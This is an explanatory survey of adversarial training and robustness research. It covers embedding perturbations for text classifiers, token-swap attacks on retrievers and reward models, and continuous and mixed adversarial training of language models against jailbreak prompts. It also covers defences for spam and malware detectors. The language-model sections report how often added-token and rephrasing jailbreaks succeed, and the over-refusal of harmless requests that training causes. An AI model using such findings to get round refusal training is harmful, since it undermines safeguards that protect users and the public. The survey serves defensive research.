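These experiments measure accuracy on unaltered text. Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't edit embeddings directly.

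### Why a ball fits words badly

The permitted perturbations form a ball around the original embeddings that may not contain the embedding of any substitute word. In the IMDB experiment, a typical normalised embedding is about 16 long, because each of its 256 entries has a variance of 1. Miyato and colleagues found that an $\varepsilon$ of 5 worked well. If the perturbation is spread evenly over 239 words, each word moves by about 0.32.

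In the baseline model, "good" and "bad" have a cosine distance of 0.361. If both embeddings have length 16, they are about 13.6 apart. Even if the whole perturbation budget were applied to one of these words, its embedding would move little more than a third of the way to the other. The perturbation is again dense, unlike an attacker's swap of a few words.

Making the ball bigger can also bring in words with the opposite meaning. The baseline's nearest neighbours to "good" are, in order, "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent". If the embeddings have similar lengths, a ball around "good" that reaches "excellent" also contains "bad". Training the model to label every point in that ball "positive" would teach it to mislabel "bad".

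Adversarial training partly corrects this arrangement. It moved "bad" from third to 19th among the neighbours of "good" and brought "great" and its nearest neighbours closer together. Swapping a word for its synonym may therefore be less likely to change the model's prediction, although Miyato and colleagues didn't test this.

Almost no point in the ball corresponds to a word. If each of 256 dimensions could take only two values, there would be about $10^{77}$ points, far more than the tens of thousands of words in a vocabulary. Training a model to resist all these perturbations can make it smoother, but it can also use up capacity on inputs that no text produces. The ball also doesn't cover other real changes, such as inserting a word, which moves every later word to a new position, or paraphrasing, which can change the order and number of words.

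Training inside the ball can still affect words outside it by making the loss less steep. HotFlip's estimate of the effect of a token swap has an upper limit:

$$\left|(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla L\right| \le \|e_b - e_a\|_2\ \|\nabla L\|_2.$$

If training halves the length of the gradient without moving the embeddings, this limit halves for every possible swap. But the limit applies only to the estimated effect of a swap, not the true effect, and training can move word embeddings further apart. Training can also penalise the length of the gradient directly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such penalties usually take less computation than adversarial training but can protect less well against targeted attacks.

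### Pointing the perturbation at real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restricted the directions in which an embedding can move. For each word, they take the ten words with the nearest embeddings and compute the unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_{10}$ that point towards them. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

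$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k d_k.$$

The gradient determines the weights $\alpha_k$, and the largest weight indicates the most damaging replacement. In one positive review, the largest weight indicated replacing "better" with "worse". That replacement makes sense as an attack on the classifier, but it may also make the review negative, so perturbing an embedding towards a real word doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies.

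Sato and colleagues had expected this restriction to reduce accuracy, but on IMDB the error was 6.08%, compared with 6.12% for their own version of the unrestricted method. With virtual adversarial training, the error was 5.66% with the restriction and 5.69% without it. Each difference is at most ten of the 25,000 test reviews. The restricted method did better by larger margins on three other datasets and slightly worse on a fourth.

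They also took the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the word the perturbation pointed towards. In one review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the prediction from negative to positive. They give such cases only as examples, and don't report how often the replacement works or whether the trained model resists word swaps better than one trained without the restriction.

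A weighted sum can still point between several words, and it can point away from a word if a weight is negative. In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) therefore let each embedding move towards only one neighbour. They pick the neighbour whose direction is closest to the unrestricted perturbation's and keep only the part of the perturbation in that direction. If the unrestricted perturbation is (0.6, 0.8) and the neighbours lie along the two axes, the embedding moves by 0.8 along the second axis. They also drop the smaller perturbations, so only a quarter of the embeddings in a review move.

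This had almost no effect on accuracy. The error on IMDB was 6.46%, compared with 6.42% for both earlier methods and 7.31% without adversarial training. The perturbed reviews were closer to ordinary language, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. The new method raised perplexity by 1.09, the unrestricted method by 4.60 and the method of Sato and colleagues by 5.93.

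The perturbation now points towards a real replacement word, but it usually doesn't go far enough to reach it. Barham and Feizi observe that all three methods tend to leave an embedding closer to its original word than to any other at the settings that worked best. Rounding to the nearest word would therefore undo most of these perturbations, as it did for the toy spam filter. Barham and Feizi didn't test their trained models against word swaps either.

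### Testing the models with token swaps

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) made this comparison directly in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker puts those passages in a better order, and a reward model rates answers during the training of other language models.

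Embedding training perturbed the embeddings with one gradient step inside a ball. Swap training made one token swap, chosen by HotFlip's formula, and applied a penalty if the swap raised the text's score. A third method made simple edits, such as typing errors and repeated words. The combined method used all three, plus examples with inserted text.

The attacker then swapped tokens in an irrelevant passage until it ranked first, or in a worse answer until it outscored the better one. The table shows how often this worked within 512 edits and how many edits it took on average, with a failure counted as 512:

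| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100%, 16 | 97.9%, 62 | 95.3%, 94 |
| Embedding perturbations | 100%, 17 | 97.6%, 76 | 92.7%, 123 |
| Simple edits | 100%, 20 | 95.2%, 106 | 88.0%, 176 |
| Token swaps | 100%, 18 | 88.3%, 178 | 68.3%, 258 |
| Combined | 100%, 24 | 94.5%, 151 | 64.7%, 272 |

Robustness to embedding perturbations carries over only weakly to token swaps. The attacker needed 7% more edits against the retriever, 23% more against the reranker and 31% more against the reward model. Even simple edits that don't use a gradient protected all three models better. Like the real attack, these edits always produce text that someone could type.

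The success rates are high partly because 512 edits can replace most of a text. Tamber and colleagues chose this large budget because a small one can make a model look robust when the attacker stopped too early. The number of edits is therefore more informative than the success rate, especially for the retriever.

Swap training had limits too. When the replacements came from another language model rather than from the gradient, the attack still succeeded against 97.0% of the swap-trained reward model's answers, compared with 99.3% without adversarial training.

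Embedding training did more for ordinary performance. It raised the retriever's average score on search benchmarks from 57.0 to 58.1, the best result of any method, and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2. The reward model's score stayed at 63.3. These gains fit Miyato and colleagues' view of the method as regularisation.

### Continuous training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but altered prompts can get around this training. Adversarial training on such prompts requires a new discrete search for each example, which *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) says often takes too much computation to be practical. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with embedding perturbations. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they intended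 the perturbations as a defence.

Every token has its own ball, whose radius is 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Ten gradient steps look for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes a particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most likely. Training then minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta) - \log f_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on an ordinary question $x'$ and its answer $y'$, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

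Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2, an earlier method that uses discrete attacks, took 299 times as much computation as their own method, measured in passes through the model. They concluded that robustness to continuous perturbations can extend to changes in real text.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated this kind of training on six models with their own settings. The table shows the success rate of one attack that adds tokens and one that rewrites the whole prompt, before and after training. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of an older reference model:

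| Model | Added tokens | Rewritten prompt | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
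| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Training took between 6 and 17 minutes per model. It made both attacks less successful on all six models, a much larger effect than in the tests on scoring models. One likely reason is that a language model can resist an attack by refusing to answer, while a scoring model still has to rank every text correctly. Consistent with this, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B had the largest relative drops in the success of attacks with added tokens, and their ordinary answers also lost the most usefulness. The tests also differ in their training steps and attack budgets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

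### Can theory explain the transfer?

Fu and Wang also offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that sees $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to another. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\varepsilon$, while the later attack changes $M$ of the original inputs by up to $\rho$. They prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

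$$\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}$$

plus a constant. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers this limit, even though the attack changes the inputs and not the embeddings.

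A lower limit on the error doesn't prove that the error itself falls, and the constant remains however large $\varepsilon$ is. The radius $\varepsilon$ may also have very little effect. If the smallest singular value is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the fraction, but raising it to only 0.05, the value in Fu and Wang's experiments, lowers the fraction by less than a thousandth of a percent. The proof uses continuous vectors as inputs, so the result doesn't address the gaps between real words.

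According to the formula, the singular values should be close together, so Fu and Wang penalized their variance. With this penalty, Vicuna-7B's ordinary answers won 65.1% of comparisons, up from 36.7%, but attacks became somewhat more successful. The new version also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself preserve more of the model's usefulness. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the penalty.

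### Moving the ball to a changed prompt

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined discrete and continuous training by changing the centre of the ball. They first rephrase a harmful request in real words, then perturb the embeddings of the rephrased version. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of $x$, the training inputs are

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

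Rephrasing a request moves its embeddings farther than a small perturbation ball allows, and gradient steps then explore the area around the rephrased version. By default, half of the training batches use rephrased requests and half use the originals, because a model trained on too few originals can become worse at refusing them.

The table compares methods on the language model Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of the tested methods succeeded, including the unaltered request. The next column shows how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered, and the last gives the estimated cost of training:

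| Training | Added tokens | Rephrased prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 85.0–97.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2, discrete | 0% | 7.5–65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Continuous only | 12.5% | 25.0–55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Rephrasing only | 55.0% | 2.5–15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Either, in separate batches | 10.0% | 2.5–15.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% | – |
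| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some added-token attacks | 2.5% | 0–5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

The ranges cover three ways of rephrasing a prompt. Continuous training, which perturbs embeddings, protects the model fairly well against added tokens but leaves it vulnerable to rephrasing, while training on rephrased prompts does the reverse. As *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes, adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training. Either method alone leaves at least two thirds of the requests open to one or more of the attacks.

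With only 40 requests, MixAT's lead over training on the two kinds of example separately, 15.0% against 22.5%, is a difference of three requests. The paper's text gives MixAT's figure as 12.5%, which would make the difference four. The results on harmless requests are stronger evidence for moving the ball, since MixAT answered 185 of the 250, compared with 118 for separate training.

This advantage doesn't hold for every model. On Llama3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of requests on which any attack succeeded from 90.0% to 25.0%, but the model answered 40.0% of harmless requests, compared with 48.4% after continuous training alone. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, MixAT did better on both measures. Attacks succeeded on 7.5% of requests instead of 82.5%, and the model answered 47.2% of harmless requests instead of 42.0%.

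Continuous training used about a tenth as much compute as R2D2 in this comparison, a much smaller saving than the factor of 299 that Xhonneux and colleagues found by counting passes. MixAT used less compute than continuous training because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took about 50% longer. Adding a discrete token search to only 10% of the training examples made training take about eight times as long on the same hardware.

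## Which training methods resist a few large changes?

Embedding training prepares a model for slight changes to every word, but most attacks on sparse inputs change a few features completely. Training against these attacks is easiest to understand in a linear model, where the attacker's best move has a simple formula.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, and the correct label $y$ is 1 or −1. The margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the classifier is right. A support vector machine, or SVM, minimises the hinge loss $\max(0,\ 1 - \text{margin})$, which is zero when the margin is at least 1.

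If an attacker may move every entry by up to $\varepsilon$, an FGSM step does the most damage and lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

If the absolute changes may instead add up to at most $c$, the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. The margin then falls by

$$c\,\max_i |w_i| = c\,\|w\|_\infty.$$

A defender should therefore penalise the L1 norm of the weights against an L-infinity attack, and the L-infinity norm against an L1 attack. Standard SVMs already penalise the L2 norm, which is the right penalty against an L2 attack.

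Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, build on a theorem that makes this pairing exact for SVMs. Suppose the attacker can divide a total budget $c$ among the training examples, and no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss is then the same as solving

$$\min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\| + \sum_i \max\left(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\right),$$

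where the norm of $w$ is the one that pairs with the attacker's. The reason is that at least one example always has a positive loss. The attacker can spend the whole budget on that example and raise the total loss by $c\|w\|$, and no other division of the budget does better.

The two penalties can favour very different weights. Suppose two inputs differ by 1 in the first feature and by 0.8 in each of three others, and the classifier must give them scores that are 2 apart. Two ways to do this are:

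| Weights | L1 norm | Loss of margin, every entry moves by 0.1 | Loss of margin, one entry moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.59 for each feature | 2.35 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The L1 penalty favours the first classifier, and the L-infinity penalty favours the second. The second is slightly worse against the dense perturbation but far better against the single large change.

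For binary features, $k\|w\|_\infty$ is only an upper limit on the damage from $k$ flips, because the attacker can flip each feature just once. The exact worst case is the top-$k$ sum, which equals this limit if $k$ flips that help the attacker all have the largest absolute weight.

An L-infinity penalty has a practical drawback. It tends to produce many weights of equal size and few zeros, so the classifier needs more memory and computation. Demontis and colleagues propose a compromise, the octagonal penalty:

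$$(1-\rho)\,\|w\|_1 + \rho\,\|w\|_\infty.$$

A larger $\rho$ spreads the weight more evenly, and a smaller one produces more zeros. With two features, the weights for which this penalty equals 1 form an octagon.

Demontis and colleagues compared five penalties on spam, using the presence or absence of 200 words, and on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. The attacker could add or remove words in the spam but only add keywords to the PDF files. Each run used 500 examples for training and 500 for testing. The SVM with the L-infinity penalty lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights. They chose each SVM's settings partly for how even its weights were and how many were zero, so the results don't show how the penalties compare when accuracy is the only goal.

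On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard SVM, although its weights were less uniform. Because the attacker could only add keywords, they could exploit the weights on keywords typical of harmless files, but not large weights on keywords typical of malware.

### Discarding small coefficients

Sparsity can also protect against dense perturbations. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) place a filter, called a sparsifying front end, before the classifier. The filter represents an image as a combination of $N$ wavelets (small local patterns), keeps the $K$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

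If the perturbation doesn't change which $K$ coefficients are largest, only the part of it along the corresponding $K$ patterns reaches the classifier. For an attacker who knows the weights but not the filter, this reduces the effect on the score to about $K/N$ of what it would be without the filter, on average over random weights. If the attacker knows both, the proof gives the same fraction multiplied by a power of $\log N$, provided the patterns are sufficiently local.

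In a test on handwritten 3s and 7s, a perturbation of an eighth of the pixel range reduced a linear SVM's accuracy from 98.20% to 0%. With a filter that kept only the largest 2% of coefficients, accuracy was 97.31% when the attacker didn't know about the filter and 94.62% when the attacker did. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to a neural network that recognises all ten digits. Against a larger perturbation, a quarter of the pixel range, the filter raised accuracy from 8.87% to 84.04%. Even the attacker who knew about the filter assumed that the same coefficients would remain the largest, so an attack without this assumption might do more damage.

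The filter can't do the same for feature flips. Marzi and colleagues show that it keeps the right coefficients if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon} > 2M,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest coefficient it should keep and $M$ is the largest L1 norm of any pattern. For a binary vector, the obvious patterns are the single features, so $\lambda$ and $M$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.5. Rounding removes dense perturbations below the same threshold. A flip changes an entry by 1, so an added feature is just as large as the genuine ones, and the filter can't tell them apart.

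### Preparing for deleted features

An L-infinity penalty limits every weight in the same way, regardless of which features occur together in real inputs. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, argue that such generic penalties can't tailor robustness to a particular task. They instead train a classifier for the worst possible deletion of features from each input.

For a linear classifier, deleting feature $i$ lowers the margin by $c_i = y\,w_i x_i$. By the top-$k$ rule, an attacker who can delete up to $K$ features picks those with the largest positive contributions, so the loss for that input becomes

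$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - y(w \cdot x + b) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max(c_{(j)}, 0)\right),$$

where the contributions $c_{(j)}$ are in descending order.

Suppose a spam message contains four suspicious words with weights 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and $b$ is −1.8. Its score is 1.7, but deleting the first word lowers it to −0.3, and the filter accepts the message. If each word instead had a weight of 0.875, the score would still be 1.7, but deleting any one word would only lower it to 0.825.

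Sorting the contributions during training looks awkward, but linear constraints can replace it. The sum of the $K$ largest positive contributions equals the smallest possible value of

$$Kz + \sum_i v_i \quad \text{subject to } z + v_i \ge c_i,\ z \ge 0,\ v_i \ge 0.$$

In the example with $K = 1$, setting $z$ to 2 and every $v_i$ to 0 gives the right answer, 2. Globerson and Roweis train classifiers for spam and handwritten digits with quadratic programming, a standard method for problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, approximate a similar problem with linear programming. They also give a version that learns from one example at a time.

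Training against deletions prepares a filter for spammers who drop incriminating words, but not directly for those who add harmless ones, because an absent word contributes nothing to $c_i$, however large its weight. The training does give some indirect protection against additions. It discourages the filter from relying heavily on one harmless word, since the filter would then misclassify legitimate messages that lose that word.

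### Weights that can't be negative

If an attacker can only add features, a defender can make evasion impossible. For example, if a linear malware detector has no negative weights and a higher score means "malicious", adding features cannot lower the score.

Kouzemtchenko applied this rule to a neural network with a single output, the malware score. Each hidden neuron computes $\max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)$, which can't fall when an input rises if all the weights are non-negative. The inputs to the next layer therefore can't fall either, and the same argument applies there and at the output. Adding features can't lower the malware score, no matter how many the attacker adds or how the attacker finds them.

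The restriction prevents the network from learning some useful rules, such as that features A and B together indicate malware unless feature C is also present. An attacker could exploit that rule by adding C, but the rule may also prevent false alarms on ordinary apps.

On the DREBIN apps, the attack by Grosse and colleagues fooled an unrestricted network on 96.7% of the malware but never fooled the restricted network. Without an attack, both networks missed 6.29% of the malware, but the restriction raised the false-alarm rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. Across all 123,453 benign apps in the collection, that would mean about 930 false alarms instead of 260. The restricted network trained for three times as long, so the restriction may reduce accuracy more than this comparison shows.

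Kouzemtchenko hoped that penalising negative weights instead of banning them would recover some accuracy, but the best such network was worse in every respect. The attack succeeded 18.86% of the time, the false-alarm rate was 1.71%, and the network missed 11.15% of unaltered malware. One possible reason is that a small negative weight in one layer can have a large effect if the next layer multiplies it by a large positive weight.

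The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can remove or disguise features. A network with non-negative weights has to base its detections on features with positive weights, and removing one of these lowers the score.

Kouzemtchenko also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another network. The distilled network appeared to resist an attack that used its own gradients, but 95.3% of the adversarial examples made for the undefended network fooled it too. Researchers call this gradient masking, because changes that fool the network still exist but an attacker can no longer find them using its gradients.

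### Adversarial training on binary features

Adversarial training doesn't restrict the weights, so it can account for attacks that remove features as well as attacks that add them. Its success depends on the attack that supplies the training examples. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested this with SLEIPNIR, a training framework that uses their four update rules for binary features.

The researchers used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows programs, with 60% for training and the rest split equally between validation and testing. At each training step, SLEIPNIR takes a batch of 16 programs, replaces the malicious ones with adversarial versions and updates the network once. It leaves the benign programs unchanged because their developers have no reason to make them look malicious. The researchers trained one network with each rule, one without adversarial training and, for comparison, a sixth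 on examples from the method of Grosse and colleagues.

The table shows the percentage of malicious test programs that each network missed under each attack:

| Training | No attack | FGSM, deterministic rounding | FGSM, randomised rounding | Bit gradient ascent | Bit coordinate ascent | Grosse and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
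| FGSM, deterministic rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| FGSM, randomised rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Bit gradient ascent | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Every adversarially trained network resisted the attack it had trained on, but most failed badly against at least one other. The network trained with bit coordinate ascent had a miss rate of 7.9% when tested against that same attack, but three other attacks raised it above 98%. Randomised rounding was clearly the best training rule, and its highest miss rate in any test was 35.0%.

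Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the variety of malicious vectors used in training. They estimated how many distinct malicious vectors each method covered, relative to ordinary training. The ratio was 4.0 for randomised rounding, 3.5 for bit gradient ascent, 2.6 for deterministic rounding and 1.0 for bit coordinate ascent. The ratio of 1.0 is consistent with bit coordinate ascent removing an original feature and restoring it at every step, which produces no new vectors. But variety doesn't fully explain the results, because training with bit gradient ascent covered more vectors than training with deterministic rounding and still gave worse protection against FGSM with deterministic rounding.

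Training with randomised rounding lowered overall accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.3%, but the rates of missed malware and false alarms changed more. The network missed 5.7% of unaltered malware, down from 8.1%, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of benign programs, up from 8.2%.

### The same defences under a stronger attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used their σ-binary attack to test an undefended network and seven defences on Android apps. Four of the defences add a second model that looks for altered inputs, two use adversarial training, and one combines both approaches. If the second model flags an app, these tests count the app as malicious. The table shows how often the attack succeeded within a given number of flips, and the false-alarm rate without an attack:

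| Defence | How it works | Up to 10 flips | Up to 50 flips | No limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| KDE | Looks for unusual activity in the last hidden layer | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 5.53% |
| DLA | Checks activity in all layers | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4.28% |
| DNN+ | Adds an output class for altered inputs | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 6.22% |
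| ICNN | Checks the input features with a separate network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 10.63% |
| AT-rFGSM | Trains against FGSM with randomised rounding | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | Trains against a mixture of attacks | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | Combines ICNN's approach with training against a mixture of attacks | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

The four defences that only add a second model give almost no protection. The median successful attack needed four flips against each, the same as against the undefended network. Adversarial training raised the median to 10 flips for AT-rFGSM, 13 for PAD-SMA and 30 for AT-MaxMA.

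AT-rFGSM uses the training rule that performed best in SLEIPNIR, where no attack got more than 35.0% of malware past the detector trained with it. The two experiments use different programs and features, so the stronger attack doesn't explain all of the difference between 35.0% and 99.45%.

The results for PAD-SMA show more clearly how weak tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. In earlier tests, it kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on flips, so each attack succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticise earlier tests of malware defences for using simple rounding, too few gradient steps and the same attack settings for every defence. In their own tests, they tuned each attack to the defence and gave the gradient-based ones 10,000 steps. Older attacks then also did far better against PAD-SMA. The best version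 of PGD succeeded 79.90% of the time, and Mimicry, which makes malware resemble benign apps without using gradients, 67.20%. Much of the difference therefore comes from running the attacks carefully rather than from σ-binary.

The attack's success also depends on whether it accounts for the second model. When σ-binary targeted only PAD-SMA's main detector, the second model caught nearly all the altered apps and the attack succeeded 3.32% of the time. Adding the second model's score to the attack's loss raised the success rate to 94.56%.

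Testing with a single attack can be just as misleading. PGD with L1 steps succeeded against AT-MaxMA 32.76% of the time, about a third as often as σ-binary.

AT-MaxMA looks like the better choice overall. It resists attacks of up to 50 flips much better than PAD-SMA and has slightly fewer false alarms. PAD-SMA does better when flips are unlimited, but only by two percentage points. Even AT-MaxMA would flag about 96 of every 1,000 benign apps, compared with 31 for the undefended network. The tests also change only feature vectors, not real apps.

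### A competition with a limit on false alarms

An Android malware competition at the 2025 security conference SaTML admitted only detectors with a false-alarm rate of at most 1% to its robustness tests, because a detector that flags a tenth of all benign apps would be of little use to an app store. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry.

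Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Each app had up to 1,461,078 binary features of the DREBIN type. The attacker could change 25, 50 or 100 of them, and the result at 100 changes decided the ranking. The attacker could add but not remove some kinds of feature.

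The attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate changes, combines and mutates the best ones, and judges them by the detector's malware score. It could query the detector without limit but didn't use its gradients. The table shows the percentage of malware that each detector caught:

| Detector | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
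| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.32 | 43.28 | 33.84 | 19.92 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.36 | 14.96 | 10.64 | 5.44 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.36 | 4.16 | 3.28 | 2.32 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.60 | 4.56 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| DREBIN | 0.36 | 77.28 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost (not entered) | 0.12 | 73.36 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SecSVM is a linear detector with more evenly spread weights than the original DREBIN detector. After 25 changes, it caught 15% of the malware, compared with less than 0.5% for DREBIN. Without an attack, its detection rate was only two percentage points lower. Spreading the weights therefore also helps with more than a million features, but most of the malware still evaded detection. SVM-CB and C-PCT were designed mainly to handle changes in apps over time.

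DeepTrust uses two adversarially trained networks in three steps:

1. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust reports that score and flags the app as malicious.
2. Otherwise, it consults the second network, which trained against weaker attacks and raises fewer false alarms. If that network's score is at least 0.5, DeepTrust reports it and flags the app. If the score is lower, an anomaly detector decides whether to accept the second network's verdict of "benign".
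3. If the anomaly detector doesn't accept it, the first network's score decides, now with a threshold of 0.5.

The first network's training allows up to 100 changed features, chosen by the size of their gradients, and uses each batch ten times. It also replaces each 0 or 1 label with an average of that label and a random forest's prediction, to discourage overconfidence. The second network's training allows up to 75 changes, uses each batch twice and keeps the original labels.

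An attacker has to fool both networks but sees only one score at a time. If the first network's score is 0.80 and the second's is 0.95, DeepTrust reports 0.80. Lowering the first score to 0.77 helps the attacker, but DeepTrust then reports 0.95, so the genetic algorithm is likely to discard the change. Some of DeepTrust's robustness may therefore come from misleading the search. An attacker with full access could lower both networks' scores together, much as σ-binary did with PAD-SMA's two models. The competition didn't include such an attack, so its results aren't comparable with the σ-binary tests.

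Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose the training settings partly by how well the networks resisted attacks with 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same budgets as in the competition. DeepTrust came close to the limit on false alarms, while SecSVM stayed below half of it. With a lower alarm threshold, SecSVM would probably have caught more malware.

The first network alone caught 47.04% of the malware after 25 changes, more than DeepTrust, but its false-alarm rate of 1.70% exceeded the limit set by the rules. After 100 changes, it caught 12.40%, compared with 19.92% for DeepTrust. Combining the networks therefore helped most against the largest attacks and brought false alarms below the limit.

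Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that such combinations work best when the networks represent apps in very different ways. They tested this with simpler versions that have no anomaly detector and flag an app if either of two networks scores it at least 0.5. Under this rule, adding a second network can never reduce the number of detections, yet the published results show one adversarially trained network catching 84.24% of unaltered malware alone and only 82.24% in combination. Swapping two rows of results would remove the contradiction, but the most dissimilar pair would then no longer have the best result after 25 changes.

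In a second track of the competition, the attack edited real apps and kept only edits that didn't break them. DeepTrust wasn't an official entrant in this track, but in the same test it caught 77.68% of the edited malware, almost as much as it caught without an attack. C-PCT caught 35.84%, SecSVM 11.68% and DREBIN 3.76%. The attack had to build and analyse a new app for every candidate, and jumps in DeepTrust's scores may have misdirected the search here too.

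None of these entries used non-negative weights, although Kouzemtchenko's network, which does use them, had a false-alarm rate below 1% on the older DREBIN apps. Its guarantee applies only to added features, so it would cover only part of the competition's feature attack, which could also remove some features.

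## What can be proved about robustness on sparse inputs?

Kouzemtchenko's guarantee for networks with non-negative weights holds against every attack that only adds features, including future ones. Most defences are supported only by test results, which a better attack can overturn. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's prediction for a given input. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

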